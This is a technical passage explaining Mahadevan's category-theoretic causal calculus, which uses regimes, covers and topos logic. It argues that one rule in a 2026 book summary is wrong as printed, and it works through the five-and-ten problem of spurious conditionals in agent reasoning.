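Mahadevan's calculus uses one causal model for each *regime*, such as a laboratory or an experimental condition. The regimes form a category, with arrows from more specific regimes to less specific ones. Some collections of regimes *cover* a broader regime. If the causal models fit together, and the condition for one of Pearl's rules holds in every regime of a cover, then the rule's conclusion holds in the broader regime. Interventions still replace mechanisms, and conditioning still requires a positive probability. Mahadevan takes the regimes, models and covers as given.

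*Rethinking AI* (Mahadevan, 2026) summarises the calculus with different rules, the second of which is wrong as printed. It lets us replace an intervention on *x* with an observation of *x* whenever some other variable is irrelevant to the outcome given *x*. In the smoking example, an unrelated coin toss is such a variable, so the rule would equate the 54% we get from surgery with the 68% we observe.

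The models are defined in a topos, whose logic is intuitionistic, so a statement can be undecided in a regime. This might leave room for conditionals about actions the agent does not take. In this logic, "if φ then ψ" holds in a regime when ψ holds in every equally or more specific regime where φ holds. Suppose the choice between the bills is open in a regime R, and two regimes are more specific than R. In one the agent takes the five and gets $5, and in the other it takes the ten and gets $10. In R, "if it takes the ten, it gets $10" holds, and "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" does not.

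In the regime where the agent takes the five, both conditionals hold because no regime below it has the agent taking the ten. An agent that has proved it will take the five is reasoning in that regime, where its spurious conclusion is true. It can compare the two options correctly only by going back to R, which gives the right answer only because the modeller included a regime where the agent takes the ten.
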